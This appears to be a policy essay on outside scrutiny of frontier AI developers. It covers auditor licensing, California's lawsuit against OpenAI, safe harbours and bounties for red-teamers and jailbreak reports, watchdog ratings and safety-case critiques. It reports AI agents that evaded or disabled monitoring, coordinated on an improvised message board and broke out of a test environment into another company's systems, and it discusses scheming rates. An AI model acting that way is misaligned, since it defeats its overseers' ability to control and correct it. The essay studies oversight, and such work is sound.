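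Specialists are harder to find than the money to pay them. If eight developers each needed ten specialists for six months of every year, their audits would take 40 full-time specialists, or most of METR's staff. METR would then have little time for research or for investigating accidents. Large accounting and consulting firms can hire faster, which is one reason they are likely to enter the market, but an experienced financial auditor doesn't necessarily know how a model might recognise that it is being tested.

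AB 1405 makes it easier for licensed accountants to enter AI auditing by treating those who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence. Those standards cover conflicts of interest in detail and require firms to decline work they cannot do competently. But they were not designed for AI, and the exemption would be safer if the state checked separately that a firm employed people who understand frontier models.

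### Licences and the circle of critics

The best argument for licensing is that developers would otherwise shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors each independently have a 20 percent chance of approving an inadequate safety case. A developer that can quietly try all five until one approves has a 67 percent chance of approval.

A licence helps because an auditor with a record of careless approvals can lose it. Fathom emphasises this threat in supporting the FRONTIER Act, which would let competing verifiers improve their methods but revoke their licences if their work failed in practice. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board. But someone has to detect careless approvals before a catastrophe occurs, so regulators would need to repeat a sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

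Licensing also does not stop a developer from dismissing a strict auditor and hiring another licensed one. Listed American companies must announce a change of auditor, disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor, and ask it to state publicly whether it agrees with their account. A similar rule for AI developers would make shopping for approval much more visible.

The case against licensing begins with the lack of agreed standards. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, and warned of inconsistent audits. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied with a comparison to financial statements, which became indispensable to businesses once auditors checked them. The Chamber's objection is serious, even though it represents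 companies that might have to pay for audits. If the state registers auditors before anyone knows how to judge them, customers may mistake registration for a sign of quality. AB 1405 tries to prevent this by requiring the state's website to disclaim any endorsement.

Licences may also go to people who think alike. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In Illinois, legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications partly to address concerns from Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Consulting developers is reasonable because they know things that legislators need to know. But if developers, safety researchers and auditors share an assumption, a licence based on their standards could exclude the people most likely to question that assumption.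 Longino's norms give the agency a reason to include engineers from older industries and people who would bear the risk.

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to be independent of the industry. A strict test of independence could exclude good critics, because much of the expertise in frontier AI belongs to people who have worked at the developers. A sensible rule would consider current interests and recent employment rather than all past employment.

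AB 1405 is also ambiguous about who must register. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Read literally, the ban might cover a watchdog that examined a developer's internal controls on its own initiative to see whether they met California law. A court would probably read the ban more narrowly, and the constitutional right to free speech should protect published criticism. The agency could remove the doubt by stating that the register covers only audits for clients. None of the audit rules above settles whether people who test models uninvited are protected.

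Both arguments are easier to satisfy if a licence is required for access but not for criticism. The state has good reason to decide who may read training records or sign a mandatory audit, because a bad auditor could leak secrets or give false assurance, but it has no comparable reason to decide who may point out a gap in a published argument. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had no licence, and having one would not have improved their objection about human oversight.

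### Government testers

The state can also test models itself. The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute has examined models from several developers before release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The government funds its work, so it does not need developers' fees, and it can use government information about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit could not lawfully see.

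But the institute does not certify models as safe or decide whether a company may release them. It tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them, so it has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers. The government department that runs the institute also wants developers' investment, and signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Government ownership therefore replaces one conflict of interest with another, though this does not mean that the institute softens its findings.

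The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can request information from a developer, demand access to a model for evaluation, and appoint independent experts to carry out that evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

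### California's suit against OpenAI

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, to demand answers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a complaint that accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. Bonta argues that this conduct was a public nuisance and broke California's unfair competition law, which also covers deceptive business practices. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable",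 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its safety improvements, its technical report and the independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The independent report does not address the main charge, because METR's agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack.

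The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, the company responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

A lawsuit makes it much harder for OpenAI to stay silent. The company can first argue that the allegations would not amount to a violation even if they were true. If the case continues, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge will settle disputes over what the company may withhold. The managers who dealt with the warnings in June and July might have to explain their decisions, which METR had no power to require. Unlike in any of the voluntary arrangements, someone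 other than the developer would decide whether the answer was good enough.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000. If the court counted one deceptive statement to each of ten million Californians, the total would be $25 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers unlawful, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

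Litigation is a poor substitute for reviewing a safety case before a model runs, because it usually takes years and starts after something has gone wrong. The judge will decide whether OpenAI broke the law, not whether its models are safe. OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to advise it to concede as little as possible, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns much. If the court ordered OpenAI to improve its monitoring, technically competent people would also have to check that it complied.

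The state is not a neutral critic either. An elected attorney general can gain from suing an unpopular company, but California also benefits from the industry's success. AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This financial interest makes it less likely that the suit reflects simple hostility to AI.

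The suit could also make developers more secretive. Part of Bonta's complaint relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that expects prosecutors to use its safety research against it may publish less. Legislators can limit this by requiring every large developer to report such failures, so that companies do not take on more legal risk by disclosing them than by staying silent. Illinois already requires some reporting, but it covers deceptive behaviour by a model only if the behaviour subverts the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could plausibly decide that many of the failures California is asking about do not meet this threshold.

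## Uninvited testers and watchdog groups

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, and anyone can compare a developer's published promises with its conduct. These critics need no licence or appointment, and no contract restricts what they publish. But they also lack the protection a contract could give them, and they usually see far less than METR or Apollo Research does.

### What an uninvited tester risks

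A developer's terms of service usually forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards. Developers aim the ban at criminals, but it also covers researchers. The simplest way to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack is to ask it to, and the request looks the same whoever makes it.

The most common penalty for uninvited testing is account suspension. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. It omits most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but it does describe an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects if they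 depend on the same account.

Lawsuits are a more remote danger. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections on copyrighted work. It is uncertain how either law applies to a person who types an unusual request into a chatbot, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

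Longpre and colleagues gathered much of their evidence from informal discussions with people who had done this research anyway. They acknowledge that they did not hear from researchers who were deterred by the risks, so nobody knows how much testing the rules prevent.

Automated enforcement adds to the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse" in 2026. The researcher had used OpenAI's tools to study a Samsung television's software, but denied using them to look for vulnerabilities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. Someone who deliberately tests a model's safeguards has good reason to expect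 a ban if studying a television can trigger one.

### What a safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action and account suspension. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two such promises. In a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and to treat their access as authorised. In a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to penalise these researchers' accounts and to reinstate any that it suspends by mistake.

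| What could happen to the tester | Can the developer's promise prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The developer suspends the account | Largely, if researchers can appeal to somebody independent |
| The developer sues | Yes |
| Another company sues because the test affected its systems | No. The developer can only confirm that the tester acted in good faith |
| The government prosecutes | No. Protection has to come from a law or from prosecutors |

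In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, said this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

The most important detail is who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. If the developer decides alone, a researcher could lose protection for finding something that embarrasses the developer. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This would give criminals little protection, because someone who used a flaw to steal data could not show that they had tried to avoid harm.

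Protecting accounts is harder because a developer often has to decide whether to block a request before it knows who sent it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance. This could work well for academics but would help a lone artist much less, and a developer might refuse to work with institutions that had criticised it, so an independent appeals process would still be necessary.

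### Reporting a flaw

Software security already has a widely used procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish it after the developer has had a fixed period, usually 90 days, to repair it. The delay protects users, and the deadline gives the developer a reason to act. Many companies also pay for useful reports through bug bounty programmes.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other colleagues proposed adapting this procedure to AI. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, rules for testers, and disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and offer a legal safe harbour. They also recommended shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects, which is especially useful for AI because a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models.

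The 90-day disclosure deadline doesn't fit every AI flaw. Programmers can often patch faulty code, but a developer may be unable to remove a behaviour from a model completely. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If a dangerous jailbreak still works after 90 days, publishing instructions would help attackers, but silence would leave customers unaware of the risk. A researcher can reduce both risks by publishing what the flaw makes possible and how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

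Critics need not delay most objections to the reasoning in a safety case. Pointing out that the case for model M omits live servers, for example, gives an attacker very little help, and the developer should hear the objection before it decides.

### What developers allow in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Developers have since opened more channels for reports but still tightly control the most sensitive tests.

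In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems other than ordinary security flaws. It covers, for example, attacks that hijack a customer's AI agent and make it leak private information. The company pays up to $7,500 for a report, according to SecurityWeek. A hijacking attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. That rule spares staff unreliable reports, but it also excludes an attack that succeeds one time in ten, which would still affect about 100 out of 1,000 people targeted.

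This public programme does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all of its biological safeguards, but only through a private programme. Controlling who tests those safeguards is reasonable, because a successful method could help someone make a weapon. But it means OpenAI still chooses who may test for one of the most serious dangers.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's main public bounty also excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, although the company accepts reports of them by email. Anthropic runs other bounty programmes for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the public policy, Anthropic promises not to sue good-faith researchers but reserves "final and sole discretion" over who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues criticised the same wording two years earlier.

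The policy also asks researchers to tell nobody about a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline for this confirmation, so the company is not under the time pressure that makes coordinated disclosure work.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a better text, and any company can adopt it. A company that does so exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue over it, even when a tester bypasses technical safeguards. The statement defines good faith by the purpose of the research and the care taken to avoid harm, and does not make the company the sole judge of it.

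### A small firm inside OpenAI's systems

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had not selected or commissioned them, though its public bug bounty invited anyone to look for security flaws.

Rai, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that the researchers gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and to OpenAI's private software repository. They submitted a proposed code change to prove they had access, but did not explore sensitive information. They reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI, which carried out an internal security review and fixed them.

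The procedure worked as it should, since the researchers took only what they needed to prove their point and the company repaired the flaws. The finding also matters for safety cases, because a developer that relies on software to contain or monitor its models has to assume that no outsider can tamper with that software. Hacktron showed that an outsider could propose a change, but did not show that OpenAI would have accepted it. A complete answer would establish whether any intruder could have altered safety software and whether anyone had used the same flaws before Hacktron.

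Amazon's researchers used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June 2026, to obtain information that they thought could help with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model. The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had declined to fix or withdraw the model when officials asked.

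Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's cyberattack abilities. The government later let the model return. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models, so observers could imagine motives for it to exaggerate or to hold back. An agreed threshold for the seriousness of a jailbreak would have been more useful than speculation about those motives.

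### How the AI Safety Index works

Watchdog groups mostly study companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

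The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then read the evidence. Each gave companies letter grades in the areas they knew best and could decide how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the scores for the six areas.

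Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and missed it by 0.02 in this one. If four reviewers had graded each area, two of them could have restored the C+ by marking OpenAI one step higher in a single area. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and DeepSeek's 0.47 is much harder to explain by variation in the reviewers' grading.

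The reviewers can establish whether a company has published a safety framework, whether its thresholds are measurable and whether it has abandoned an earlier promise, but not whether its safeguards work. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. A company that tests its models carefully in secret may therefore get the same grade as one that hardly tests. The index also covers too many practices for the reviewers to examine one argument in depth, the way the engineers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case did from public documents.

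The Hugging Face attack shows both the value and the limits of reviewing public documents. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and advised it to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use became widespread. That advice addressed a weakness close to the one that mattered in the attack. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI staff had already seen agents using an improvised message board, but the reviewers could not have known from public documents that something was already going wrong.

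Two of the ten indicators for information sharing deserve less weight. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement for good reasons. With equal weights, however, these two indicators would make up only about 3 percent of the overall grade.

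### Did the companies respond?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier years.

The questions can uncover facts that companies would not otherwise publish. In 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. OpenAI said it made the final decision on which parts of outside testers' reports appeared in its safety documents. Outsiders cannot verify such answers, but an employee or a court could later expose a false one.

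There is less evidence that the grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, and the law is the more likely cause. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, even though three editions of the index had already come out.

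### Holding OpenAI to its promises

The Midas Project, a small watchdog led by Tyler Johnston, makes narrower claims. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

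OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, as *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this ability, only indirect ones.

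The reply gave reasons, each of which critics could dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. That argument is hard to fault, because a company that interprets its own rules after breaking them can excuse almost anything. But rereading the framework could not settle how independently the model worked. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

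The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared in autumn 2026, instead compares OpenAI's conduct with the terms of an agreement the company signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The agreement kept OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in control of the company. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) had published a similar assessment in September, which also considered what the Hugging Face attack meant for those commitments.

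One term required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its purpose, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement but a weak one of OpenAI's compliance, because the attorney general had agreed to require only one more independent director.

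Other parts of the report card are less careful. Its claim that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams links to a blog called The AI Career Lab instead of company statements. It also asserts that nobody could ever have expected OpenAI to put its mission before profit, which suggests its authors had reached their verdict before they began.

OpenAI has no duty to answer a report card, but the attorney general can enforce the agreement and is probably its most important reader. His November lawsuit relied on other laws, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to the agreement.

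### The subpoenas of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, according to NBC News. It issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owned the competitor xAI and was suing over OpenAI's restructuring.

Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. By his account, OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had supported SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's advocates. Johnston said OpenAI had asked The Midas Project for the names of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He denied that Musk had funded his group.

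Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Calvin had left out important facts. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. He presented the subpoena as a normal part of litigation. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

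OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. A competitor could secretly pay for criticism, as tobacco companies paid for doubt about the dangers of smoking, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI could have asked each group just whether Musk or anyone acting for him had funded or directed its work on the restructuring. If Calvin and Johnston described the demands accurately, OpenAI asked for much more than it needed. Small nonprofits have to pay lawyers to resist such demands, and legislators or employees may stop talking to a group if they fear that OpenAI will read their messages.

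The suspicion about Musk also fits poorly with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, in which Musk's company received an F and OpenAI a C.

### Motive and evidence

Many watchdogs openly want to change the law or slow AI development. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the index's seven reviewers, even though the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Readers should know this, particularly when they look at OpenAI's grade. But a campaigning aim does not make a claim false, and it matters less when others can check the claim.

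| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Yes, by comparing two lists of names |
| OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Mostly. Anyone can read the framework, but people disagree about its meaning |
| GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long periods | Only partly. Outsiders can test the released model, but OpenAI itself had no definitive test |
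| OpenAI appointed Christiano to improve its public image, as the *OpenAI Report Card* suggests | No. Even the timing fits other explanations |

A critic's motive hardly matters for the first claim, which a reader can confirm in minutes. It matters more for the last, where the reader has to rely mostly on the critic's judgement.

Motive also affects which facts a critic reports. If a developer kept 18 of its 20 safety promises, a watchdog could describe only the two broken ones without saying anything false, and readers might conclude that the company seldom keeps its word. A watchdog can guard against this by publishing everything it checked. The Future of Life Institute does this better than most, since it applies the same indicators to every company and publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers. However, it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether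 Revanur graded OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

Developers have motives too, and they control most of the evidence. A developer may learn something useful about a critic by asking who paid for the criticism, but it still has to address what the critic found. OpenAI did better on this point in February 2026, when it responded to The Midas Project, a group it had subpoenaed the year before, by making arguments about the framework's wording and the model's abilities.

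## Critics from outside the AI safety community

METR, Apollo Research and the Future of Life Institute are separate from the developers they criticise, but they belong to the same AI safety community as many of the developers' own safety researchers. That community is a loose network of people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Most safety engineers, AI ethics researchers and people already harmed by AI systems are outside it. They often question what its members take for granted, such as how to build a safety case and which harms it should cover.

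### Shared employers, donors and forums

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises how close-knit the AI safety community is. Funders, non-profit researchers and developers' staff cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or partners. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has provided more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

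People also move between the organisations. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. METR grew out of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Christiano later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was earlier lead author on an Apollo Research paper about safety cases for scheming.

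A few people have written much of the literature on AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues list 13 examples, 11 of which name individual authors. Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute each co-wrote five of the 11. The list is only illustrative, but it suggests how far a few people's assumptions could spread. None of the listed research had been formally peer reviewed, which the York group attributes to how fast the field moves.

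Much of the discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. A safety engineer who found a gap in a safety case could publish the finding elsewhere, but the people who most needed it might never see it.

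The network also influences people outside it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how its ideas spread through online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that hosted a talk on this research, members continue to influence global debate about AI through their jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies a risk of monoculture in this and proposes that researchers publish enough of their material for outsiders to challenge their claims.

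### Who counts as qualified

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists persuade the public that some people are doing science and others are not, a practice he called boundary-work. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) explains that scientists describe their field in ways that set it apart from its rivals, which can bring them authority and money and protect them from political interference.

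One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures on science in Victorian London and had two kinds of rival, the clergy and engineers. The clergy claimed that prayer could end epidemics, so Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and researchers would compare death rates before and after. Nobody carried it out, but by encouraging it he presented science as the field that tests its claims. Engineers were harder to compete with in this way because their steam engines and telegraphs plainly worked, so against them he presented science as theoretical. Gieryn concludes that scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on whom they need to keep out.

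AI developers and evaluators do boundary-work when they call a critic "not technical" or a harm "not a safety issue". These descriptions may be accurate, but they are suspicious if developers or evaluators change them to suit themselves. For example, a developer might cite aviation to give its safety case authority, then say that AI is too new for aviation's methods when an aviation engineer objects.

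It is fairer to judge critics by what they can do. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work competently, from interactional expertise, which is knowing the field's language well enough to discuss the work with those who can do it, without being able to do it oneself.

Neither kind requires a degree. Collins and Evans re-examine the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. The farmers were not scientists, but government scientists needed their knowledge of how the sheep grazed to give good advice. Collins and Evans do not conclude that everyone is an expert, and their theory sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less. They also separate expertise from political rights, so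 a person may deserve a say in a decision without knowing much about the technology.

In the example of model M, a safety engineer can find hazards and needs only interactional expertise in machine learning to ask whether M can reach live servers. A machine learning researcher can judge whether M held back in a test but may know little about how large systems fail. The staff who make urgent repairs may have neither background, but they know that people skip the staged release.

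### The safety engineers' objection

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reply that this record supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods behind it. The two sides agree on what a safety case is. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard that the York group also cites.

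Feakins and colleagues give several examples of AI researchers borrowing from safety engineering without following its practice. One influential paper suggests turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, although engineers value safety cases partly because they can adapt the argument to each system. The same paper recommends reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This second objection is weaker than the first, because a method that one ministry rejected might still help reviewers challenge an AI developer.

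A more important disagreement is over when a developer's culture matters. One paper from the UK AI Security Institute implies that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more likely, since people need a careful organisation most when they cannot fully understand the system. The Hugging Face attack supports their view, because better tests of the model would not have made OpenAI's staff act on the warnings they had already seen.

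The York group also builds an example of its own. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument deals with two hazardous events. In one, a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. In the other, it has abilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. In outline, the reasoning about weapons is:

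1. The model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove every relevant passage.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but some harmful answers still get through.
3. It adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. It records the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or pay for further protection. The owner must also consider side effects, such as a model that flatters users because people rewarded it for pleasing answers.

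The last step is the easiest for AI developers to omit. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment could reduce scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but a model that schemed in 1 percent of a million opportunities would scheme 10,000 times. Under the York method, somebody would have to accept the remaining risk openly or reduce it further.

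The example safety case from Feakins and colleagues is an outline and has not guided a real decision. Its evidence comes from existing AI safety research, so a better-organised argument could still rest on weak tests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of the quantitative methods used in older industries will probably not work for AI. They also question why AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, yet their own top claim is limited to catastrophes too. Their criticism of the process is convincing, but they have not shown that their version would lead to safer decisions.

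No AI safety researcher seems to have published a direct reply, although the paper came out in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. Earlier writing from within the field offers two partial answers. UK AISI argued that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, so testing for those abilities was enough, but that more capable models might need other arguments. This was reasonable for weak models but is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken out of a developer's test environment and into another company's systems.

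The other answer is that developers may be unable to meet the engineers' standard in time. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if developers built AI that outperformed top human experts within four years, they would have a less than 20 percent chance of making safety cases that justify high confidence. The author also thinks the more responsible companies probably should not hold back on their own for that reason.

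Going ahead without a sufficient safety case conflicts with safety engineering, where an operator is not supposed to run a dangerous plant it cannot justify. A careful AI developer could reply that stopping would only let a less careful competitor go first. Even if that is right, the developer should say that it is going ahead because of competition and that its safety case is inadequate.

### Which harms should a safety case cover?

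AI ethics researchers study how AI systems affect people, focusing on fairness, accountability and privacy. Many of the harms they document would fall outside an AI safety case. A widely cited 2024 framework defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale, and who gets to decide.

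In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini consider a simple definition of AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased algorithms and invasions of privacy would clearly qualify, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in AI safety often treat this work as marginal or as belonging to another field. How AI safety is defined helps determine which concerns institutions hear when they discuss it.

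In early 2022, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, criticised AI safety and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, in a series of Twitter posts. A member of the effective altruism movement replied that of course people should work on technology's present harms too. Some other members thought this conceded too much. One argued that critics overstate present harms and that problems such as global poverty deserve the effort more, adding that Gebru's way of reasoning seemed incompatible with the movement's. Another said that people who care only about those alive today still have a strong reason to worry about AI.

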